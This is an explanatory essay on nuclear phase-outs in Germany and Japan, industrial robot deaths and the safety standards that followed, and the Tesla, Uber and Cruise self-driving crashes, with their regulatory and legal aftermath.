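Closing a reactor removes the risk that it will melt down, but other sources have to replace its electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how the extra pollution affected death rates.

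In an early version of their paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that came from an estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, valued at roughly $7.6 million each. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) and other commentary spread the $12 billion figure widely. The version published in 2022 gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

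These deaths are estimated from research on how pollution affects mortality, and their value in money is a matter of convention. The estimate also depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. If the closures encouraged it to build wind and solar power faster, the study overstates the harm. Many of the reactors would also have closed within the next decade under the plan from 2000, so the reaction to Fukushima did not cause all of the harm.

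None of this seems enough to reverse the conclusion. The pessimistic forecast by Wheatley and his colleagues is a 50 percent chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 years. Spread evenly over about 440 reactors, that risk would have given Germany's 17 about a 0.045 percent chance of such an accident each year. If the accident cost €200 billion, the expected loss would be about €90 million a year. Even if it cost ten times as much, the expected loss would be about €900 million a year, well below the €3 billion at the bottom of the published range. The calculation is rough because averages are unreliable when a single event can outweigh all the others, but the gap is large.

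### Cold weather and electricity prices in Japan

Japan replaced nuclear power mainly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regional price increases, which reached 38 percent, with electricity use and with deaths at different temperatures. The increases varied partly because some power companies had relied more on reactors than others. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

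They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. Csereklyei found no reports of immediate deaths from radiation.

Scaling up from large cities is risky because rural homes and their heating differ. The government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later studied those campaigns in *Energy Saving May Kill* and found additional deaths mainly on extremely hot days, when people cut back on air conditioning. Their result supports the view that the shutdown killed people, but it means prices were only part of the reason. Neither study was designed to measure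 deaths from burning more fossil fuel, so neither estimate is a full count.

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after Fukushima was partly justified. The country had just learned that its tsunami defenses were inadequate and its regulator was too close to the industry, and inspecting the other plants would have taken time in any case. Keeping almost all of them closed for four years or more is harder to defend.

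### Which countries have changed their minds

By 2026 several governments had reversed course, but reopening a plant is much harder than repealing a law:

| Country | Decision to leave | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 and later lifted the limit on their number |
| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | The government backed a bill for new reactors in 2025; none operates |
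| Belgium | Phase-out law, 2003 | Parliament repealed the law in 2025, after several reactors had closed |
| Germany | Phase-out law, 2011 | The last three reactors closed in April 2023; none has reopened |
| Switzerland | Government decision, 2011 | Existing reactors still run; the government proposed lifting the ban on new ones in 2025 |
| Japan | No law; reactors stayed off | About 15 reactors have restarted since 2015 |

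The National (2026) reported that Americans have warmed to nuclear power too, partly because AI data centers have helped push up electricity bills. Microsoft has signed a deal to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island. This is the undamaged reactor, which was shut down for refueling when the other one melted. It stayed shut until October 1985 and closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

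The American safety regime is now under pressure. President Trump's executive orders have shifted significant licensing authority to the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power, and Just Security warns that this could recreate the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974. Price-Anderson has been more stable, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

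## Industrial robots since the deaths of 1979 and 1981

In January 1979, a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He is the first person known to have been killed by a robot, but his death had almost no influence on the rules for industrial robots. Japan introduced the first binding rules after a death there in 1981 that attracted much more attention.

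### The deaths of Williams and Urada

The Flat Rock plant kept castings on high storage racks, and a system built by Litton Systems fetched them with one-ton carts that carried mechanical arms. On January 25, 1979, Williams climbed to the third level to look into a malfunction, and a cart struck him from behind and crushed him. This account comes from the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), which dates the death a day later than other sources do. Co-workers found his body after about half an hour.

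His estate sued Litton for negligent design and for failing to warn him of the danger. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and the jury reached a verdict in two and a half hours. In August 1983, the jury awarded $10 million for negligence and breach of an implied warranty, the unwritten promise that a product is fit for its purpose. The estate later settled for less, and Litton admitted no fault.

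In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, climbed over a safety fence to check a faulty robot, and its arm pinned him against another machine. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada's co-workers didn't know this and could not free him. Accounts differ on why the arm moved. McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues (2022) write in *The Self-Driving Car* that he accidentally hit the "on" switch as he climbed, which suggests the switch was badly placed. In an earlier summary of what appears to be the same case, the robot was already running, which suggests he knowingly took a risk.

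Newspapers reported Urada's death that December as the first killing by a robot. When the International Labor Organization warned about robot safety in May 1985, it cited Urada's death rather than Williams's, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Even US government researchers overlooked Williams. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called a death in July 1984, almost a year after the Williams verdict, the first publicly documented case in the United States. They may not have counted Litton's carts as robots, because the industry then defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator.

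### The rules that followed

Japan had more than 90,000 robots by 1982, according to *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the government's industrial safety institute. In Japan, too, a proposal came before any famous accident. Sugimoto proposed draft safety requirements for robots in 1977, in a paper that also covered 18 accidents with injuries.

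In June 1983 Japan's Labor Ministry amended its workplace safety ordinance, and most of the changes took effect on July 1. Employers had to put up fences or railings, or take similar precautions, while a robot was running. Before an inspection or repair, they generally had to stop the robot, lock its switch and post a notice. Workers programming a moving robot needed written procedures and a way to stop it, and employers had to check the wiring, brakes and emergency stop before the work began. In *Labor Law*, a review of Japanese legislation in 1983, Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito attributed the amendment to a growing number of deaths and injuries and complained that it had come "belatedly".

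The American death in 1984 happened at a small Michigan die-casting company that had bought a used robot. A 34-year-old operator entered the robot's working area while it was running, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung around and pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled partway through its programmed movement but kept pressing on his chest. A co-worker went to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The operator died five days later.

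Sanderson and colleagues, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), concluded that the main cause may have been the man's behavior. He had finished a week's training only three weeks earlier, and the course had warned him not to enter. But their description of the site gives at least as much reason to blame the layout. The railing around the robot left a 32-inch gap beside the safety gate. The pole, a safety device meant to stop the arm if it moved erratically, created the place where the robot crushed him.

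NIOSH, which does research but cannot make rules, issued an alert to employers that December. Other guidance followed, most of it voluntary:

| Year | Document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Japan's amended ordinance | Binding on employers |
| 1984 | NIOSH alert | Advice |
| 1986 | R15.06, the American robot standard | Voluntary |
| 1987 | Robot safety guidelines from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Advice |
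| 1992 | ISO 10218, the international robot standard | Voluntary, though many buyers and some governments rely on it |
| 2006 and 2011 | ISO 10218 revised and split into two parts, one for robot makers and one for the firms that install robots | As above |

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates the origins of the American standard to 1982, before the Williams verdict and the Michigan death. A draft was circulating by 1984.

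### Fence, stop and lock

These documents set out much the same design. A fence keeps people out of the robot's reach while it is running. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Anyone who goes in to do maintenance first turns off the power switch and puts a personal padlock on it, a procedure called lockout. Nobody can restart the robot until that person has come out and removed the lock.

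The interlock can't replace the padlock, because the robot can run again if somebody closes the gate while a worker is still inside. In one of the four early Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues described, a worker similarly started a welding robot without realizing that a colleague was within its reach.

Programmers sometimes need the robot to move while they stand next to it, so the standards require it to run slowly then. The 1984 American draft required a slow speed, but Sanderson and colleagues noted that no experiment had established what speed was safe. The international standard later adopted a limit of 250 millimeters per second, about a fifth of walking pace.

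### How some robots lost their fences

A fence takes up a lot of floor space and rules out jobs in which a person and a robot handle the same part. From 2006, ISO 10218 allowed people to share a workspace with a robot under certain conditions. One method uses sensors to keep the two apart. The robot slows or stops when a person comes within a protected distance, which is how far the person could walk plus how far the robot could travel before the robot comes to rest. If the robot needs half a second to react and stop, someone walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.8 meters in that time, so the protected distance has to be more than 0.8 meters.

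Another method accepts that the robot may touch people and limits how hard. A technical specification published in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. They came largely from tests in which German researchers pressed on 100 volunteers to find the point at which pressure became painful. The specification treats the body as a spring and converts a force limit into a speed limit:

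*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

*F* is the highest permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m*ₕ and *m*ᵣ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For a brief blow to the chest, *F* is 280 newtons, *k* is 25,000 newtons per meter and *m*ₕ is 40 kilograms. A light robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms could move at up to 0.54 meters per second. At 150 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.32 meters per second. Designers of collaborative robots therefore make them light and accept that they will be slow, and factories still fence off heavy, fast robots. The calculation also assumes a blunt contact, so it does not cover a robot that holds a knife, which is dangerous at almost any speed.

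The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved most of the rules for robots that work alongside people into the main standard. It also replaced the idea of a "collaborative robot" with that of a "collaborative application", because an arm that is safe carrying a sponge may not be safe carrying sheet metal. Other changes include more explicit requirements for the reliability of safety controls, new robot classes with matching tests, and a requirement to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety.

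### Whether the fence was lock-in

The fence has lasted more than 40 years, but that alone doesn't make it a case of lock-in, because Mahoney's stricter test also requires a contingent starting event. Chance played little part here. As Murashov et al. observed in 2016, most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings, and a machine that can't detect people has to be kept away from them. Factories had put guards on presses and saws long before they had robots, and Urada's plant already had a fence with a power cutoff when he died. If the first famous accident had happened somewhere else, the rules would probably have been much the same.

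Japan's binding version was slower to change. In practice, its government required fences for any robot with a motor above 80 watts, even after the international standard had begun to allow other methods. *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) found that the ordinance no longer matched Japan's own industrial standards, and proposed that the rules follow changes in technology. In December 2013, seven years after ISO first allowed other methods, the ministry issued a notice that let employers leave out the fence if they had assessed the risks or followed the ISO standard. Since a notice was enough to change the practice, it cannot have been very hard to change.

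The assumption that a robot stays in one place may be a more durable part of the early design. Engineers have had to write separate standards for mobile robots and are still working on one for robots that walk.

### Why the United States has no binding robot standard

OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has never issued a binding standard specifically for robots, partly because of timing. When Congress created the agency in 1970, it gave OSHA two years to turn existing industry standards into law without the usual procedure. That period ended in 1973, and the first American robot standard did not appear until 1986.

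Since then OSHA has had to propose each new rule, hear objections and be ready to defend it in court. It has to show that the hazard is significant and that employers can afford the remedy. Between 1981 and 2010 OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a major standard. That effort is hard to justify for a machine that kills one or two workers a year, particularly when other rules already cover much of the danger.

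Those other rules include general requirements to guard machines and, since 1989, to lock off power during maintenance. Routine adjustments during production are partly exempt from the lockout rule, so employers and OSHA can disagree about whether it covers a quick job such as clearing a jam. OSHA can also cite an employer under its "general duty" clause for ignoring a recognized hazard that is likely to cause death or serious harm, and inspectors can point to R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognizes the hazard. The voluntary standard therefore has some legal weight, and its committee can revise it much faster than OSHA could rewrite a regulation. However, OSHA usually has to prove more in a general duty case than when an employer has broken a specific rule.

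### Workers' compensation and the case against Ford

Williams's estate sued Litton rather than Ford because of workers' compensation. Under this system, an employer pays an injured worker's medical costs and part of the lost wages, regardless of fault. In return, the worker generally gives up the right to sue the employer. A family can still sue the company that made the machine, which is often the only defendant from whom they can seek full damages.

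Litton tried to recover the cost from Ford, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams to Litton's training and had let him into the racks with the lockout system off. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). Compensation law protected Ford from having to contribute to the damages, and the judges would not read an unwritten promise to reimburse Litton into the companies' contract. A maker in Litton's position could recover only if the employer had expressly agreed to pay, or if the maker was liable purely for someone else's fault. The jury had rejected Litton's claim that it was blameless, and no court had to decide whether Ford shared the blame.

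The one death in the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues examined cost the compensation system $154,863, compared with the $10 million verdict against Litton. The comparison is rough, since the cases come from different states and Litton's settlement was smaller than the verdict. The employer trains the workers and enforces lockout, yet the manufacturer faces the larger bill. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to design for careless customers and to put reimbursement clauses in their contracts. Whether they should bear the larger cost is a question for the economics of liability.

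### What the American death records contain

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts 41 deaths over those 26 years. Federal injury codes had no category for robots, so Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the written descriptions in the national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had been involved.

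The method probably missed some cases. Descriptions were short before 2011, and the search left out terms such as "manipulator". Business Insurance, in *Robot safety works both ways*, reported an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is higher even though it covers two fewer years. The gap may be due to different definitions of a robot.

In 32 of Layne's 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records described the task for 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers do these short jobs under pressure to restart the line. In 2018, a 63-year-old American worker adjusted a sensor and had the robots restarted to check whether the problem was fixed. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes how he watched two full cycles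 from safety, then stepped in during the third and was killed by a robotic arm.

Deaths hardly changed, from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, while the number of robots per American manufacturing worker rose about eightfold over three decades. Deaths per robot must therefore have fallen sharply. The real fall may have been larger, because the later records were more detailed.

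Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths and usually less dramatic. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020. Annual claims fell by 51 percent overall, and from 68 to 23 in manufacturing. Ohio lost roughly a third of its factory jobs over the same years, so manufacturing claims per job fell by about half. The paper suggests that newer safety standards may partly explain the decline, but it has no comparison group and no count of the robots in use. It also classifies three quarters of the claims as "collaborative", a label broad enough to include welding and material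 handling. Force-limited robots hardly existed in 2001, so they can't account for all of those claims.

### Whether robots made factories safer overall

A robot that occasionally injures a welder could still prevent more injuries than it causes if it does the most dangerous welding. Finding out whether robots reduce injuries overall requires comparing places that adopted more robots with places that adopted fewer.

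Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied robot use and workplace injuries in American regions from 2005 to 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers went with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. If the robots caused that whole difference, each one prevented around nine injuries a year, which is hard to believe. The injury data come from larger employers in hazardous industries, which probably had more robots per worker than their regions did on average, and this would explain part of the estimate's size. The finding that injuries fell as robot use rose is more credible than the estimate of how much they fell.

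Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, also found fewer nonfatal injuries but more deaths. They estimated each state's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the pace of automation in the same industries in Europe, so that local booms and slumps would not distort the comparison. A 10 percent increase in exposure reduced nonfatal injuries by 0.9 percent and raised fatal ones by 1.3 percent. For 1996 to 2010, this implies about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year. They still valued the benefit of fewer injuries at several times the cost of the additional deaths.

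The 42 deaths are difficult to reconcile with Layne's count, which averages fewer than two a year. Even if he missed most cases, robots striking people could account for only a small part of the increase. The rest would have to come from indirect effects, such as workers moving into more dangerous jobs, or from some other difference between the states. By contrast, *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) found that in Europe a 10 percent increase in robots reduced injuries by nearly 2 percent and deaths by less than a tenth of a percent. The gains appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. Research on Chinese cities, summarized by its authors on VoxDev, also links robots to safer workplaces. On balance, robots have probably reduced ordinary injuries, but their effect on deaths remains uncertain.

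### A restart in South Korea in 2026

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

On September 21, 2026, workers at an Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong were testing a robot that loads products onto pallets when it developed a problem. According to *Robot Restarted With Worker Still Inside* (Seol, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24, the staff stopped the machine, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave the area. They then restarted it without noticing that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

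Japan's 1983 ordinance was meant to prevent this kind of accident. A padlock on the power switch, with the key in the man's pocket, would probably have prevented this one. The staff stopped the robot but seem to have relied on a spoken instruction to clear the area.

The legal consequences could be much more severe than those Ford faced in 1979. The plant falls under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022. Executives can face a year or more in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won if a worker dies because they neglected their safety duties. Those duties extend to contractors' employees. The labor ministry ordered work at the accident site to stop on the day the man died. In late September the police and the ministry were still investigating whether anyone had broken the law.

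## Self-driving car crashes from 2016 to 2023

Self-driving cars share the road with the public and can't be fenced off like factory robots. Three American accidents made that danger widely known. In 2016 a driver died while Tesla's Autopilot was steering his car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Congress passed no law in response to any of them. Most changes came from the companies themselves or from state officials acting against a single company. The main federal measure was a 2021 order that required companies to report crashes.

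### Joshua Brown and Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver still has to watch the road. The car was going 74 miles an hour, 9 above the limit, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed Brown.

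According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Brown never braked. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The automatic brakes did not react either, because Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane. None of the manufacturers that regulators surveyed had designed theirs for crossing traffic.

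Brown's death was the first of its kind to get wide attention in the United States, but it may not have been the first anywhere. Gao Yaning had died in a Tesla in China that January, and his family said Autopilot was on.

After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars, investigated whether Autopilot had worked as designed, and in January 2017 it found no defect. The NTSB asked whether the design suited the people who would use it. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, but added that Autopilot's design had let him ignore the road for long periods. Both findings can be true, but the NTSB's question was more useful because a system can work exactly as designed and still be easy to misuse in predictable ways.

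NHTSA also reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40 percent less often after the company installed the steering feature. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data and found in 2019 that mileage was missing for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. Neither figure is strong evidence about Autopilot's effect on crashes, because both count all the miles the cars drove, whether or not it was on.

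In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before getting a warning. After three warnings, the software disabled the steering feature for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, including roads that the owner's manual warned against. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to find a better test of attention than a hand on the wheel. It also asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report their crashes and the miles driven with the systems on.

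In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot went under a truck trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB gave nearly the same cause, but this time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system. The board later recommended that NHTSA examine Autopilot for defects, but NHTSA (2020) asked the board to close the recommendation. Fourteen months later, under a new administration, NHTSA opened a defect investigation after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, six years after the NTSB described the problem.

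### How Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving test car. The car had been approaching at about 45 miles an hour and hit her at 39. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

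The car's sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds earlier. From the car's data, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
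| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with a collision imminent |

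The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. The car's measurements showed Herzberg moving steadily toward its lane for several seconds, but whenever the software changed the type it had assigned her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

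The software then waited another second by design, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 *g* (about 7 meters per second squared), the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could act. It did not alert the operator during that second. Afterward it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

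The deliberate delay probably mattered less than the earlier mistakes. By a rough calculation, braking at 0.71 *g* starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles an hour. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car predicted her path, began braking more than four seconds before it would have reached her, and avoided the collision.

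The Volvo had its own automatic brakes, but Uber's system turned them off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its brakes on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain broadly supports the finding.

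That left the operator, Vasquez, as the only safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

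Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The unit had no safety department. Decades of research had shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and get worse at it as the machine improves. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

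### The response in Arizona and Washington

Uber stopped testing at all its sites the day after the crash. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. His 2015 order had let companies test with almost no conditions. The suspension applied only to Uber, and other companies kept driving. Uber returned to public roads that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It had gone back to two people per car, switched on Volvo's automatic emergency braking and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It had also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions even if the object's classification changed.

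The NTSB made six recommendations, including two that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars and evaluate those reports. At the time, only 16 companies had filed a voluntary report, while 62 held testing permits in California. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers did not yet agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward. NTSB member Jennifer Homendy had already complained that the regulator had "put technology advancement here before saving lives," AZPM reported.

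Two more recommendations asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission with a safety plan, and to have experts review it. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closing date for these or for the two to NHTSA. In December 2020, the board closed the fifth, which asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the crash. In April 2024, it closed the sixth, on Uber's safety management system, more than three years after Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Closing a recommendation does not mean anyone carried it out. The best-documented changes are the ones Uber made itself, mostly before the NTSB finished its report.

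Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She had broken a clear rule, but she had no say in the braking software or in the decision to have her work alone, so convicting her did little to make a company reconsider either.

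A federal self-driving bill was before the Senate when Herzberg died. The House had passed its version, the SELF DRIVE Act, in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved the similar AV START Act that October. Both would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars and let each manufacturer sell tens of thousands of cars a year that did not meet existing federal standards, up from 2,500. Several Democratic senators were already holding up the Senate bill on safety grounds before the Tempe crash. The crash strengthened their case, and the bill's sponsors gave up on it at the end of 2018.

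The bill would also have made companies file safety reports with NHTSA, which is close to what the NTSB asked for a year later. By blocking it, the senators preserved the states' powers but left companies without a federal duty to report. The accident helped prolong the absence of a federal law, an effect that histories of famous statutes tend to miss.

### What one death says about a fleet's safety

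Uber never published an exact mileage for its test cars. It announced two million self-driven miles in late 2017, and people usually put the total at the time of the crash at about three million. One death in three million miles is 33 per 100 million miles, compared with roughly 1.2 for human drivers. The comparison is very weak, but it puts the death rate for Uber's cars at nearly 30 times the rate for human drivers.

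At human drivers' rate of deaths per mile, three million miles would produce 0.036 deaths on average. If deaths are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.036), or 3.5 percent, so a death in that distance would have been unlikely but plausible even if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with one death. Let *λ* be the expected number of deaths. For an exact 95 percent interval, the lower limit is the *λ* at which one or more deaths would have a 2.5 percent chance. The upper limit is the *λ* at which one death or none would have a 2.5 percent chance:

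1 − *e*^(−*λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* = 0.0253

*e*^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*) = 0.025, so *λ* = 5.57

Dividing both by three million miles gives a range of 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. Other mileages give different ranges:

| Miles driven before one death | Deaths expected at the human rate | 95 percent interval, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, if 2 million | 0.024 | 1.3 to 279 |
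| Uber, if 3 million | 0.036 | 0.8 to 186 |
| Uber and Waymo together, 8 million | 0.096 | 0.3 to 70 |
| Tesla Autopilot at Brown's death, 130 million | 1.56 | 0.02 to 4.3 |

The Uber result depends on the uncertain mileage. If its cars had driven less than about 2.1 million miles, the interval would exclude the human rate. Waymo's five million miles arguably belong in the count too, because a death in one of its cars would have raised the same question. The last row is Tesla's own comparison. After Brown died, the company pointed out that Autopilot had gone 130 million miles before its first known death, while Americans in general had one every 94 million. This comparison also relied on a single death, so it was no better evidence that Autopilot was safe than the Uber death was that Uber's cars were dangerous.

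The human rate is also probably too high to be a fair benchmark, because it includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and fast rural highways. Uber tested at up to 45 miles an hour on roads it had mapped, with a trained person at the wheel, so a fairer benchmark would make it look worse. The American rate for pedestrian deaths alone is about 0.2 per 100 million miles, well below Uber's interval. But nobody would have chosen that comparison before a pedestrian died, and choosing the category after an accident makes almost any accident look bad.

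A company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers do. That is more than 80 times the distance Uber's cars had driven. The investigation was much more informative than the count of deaths and miles because it found that the software discarded a pedestrian's past movements whenever it reclassified the pedestrian. That fault would recur with other pedestrians, however many miles the fleet had driven.

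### Cruise's collision and its account to regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, called this second collision unavoidable. But the car's software then mistook the frontal impact for a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver who had just run someone over would probably have kept the car still and got out to look.

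Cruise's driverless service ended mostly because of what the company did after its car dragged a pedestrian. Some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators the next day. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with officials. Cruise meant to play the full video at each meeting, but a poor internet connection sometimes prevented it. According to Fortune (2024), the company never mentioned the dragging aloud and preferred to let the "video speak for itself." Cruise also gave reporters an incomplete clip.

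California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The software engineer Dan Luu lists the department's complaints in a condensed version of the later inquiry. One was that the video Cruise showed had left out the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The department had already made Cruise halve its fleet in August, after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide.

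Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, whereas the NTSB investigates without a client. The firm's 195-page report criticized Cruise's leaders for poor judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that both companies were the firm's clients, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out those at General Motors.

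The penalties came the following year:

- In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities commission $112,500. It had faced a possible $1.5 million and had offered $75,000, Fortune reported.
- In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.
- In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. In return, prosecutors deferred the case on conditions.

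The November admission suggests that the law firm's conclusion was too generous to Cruise. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for the collision. They totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise.

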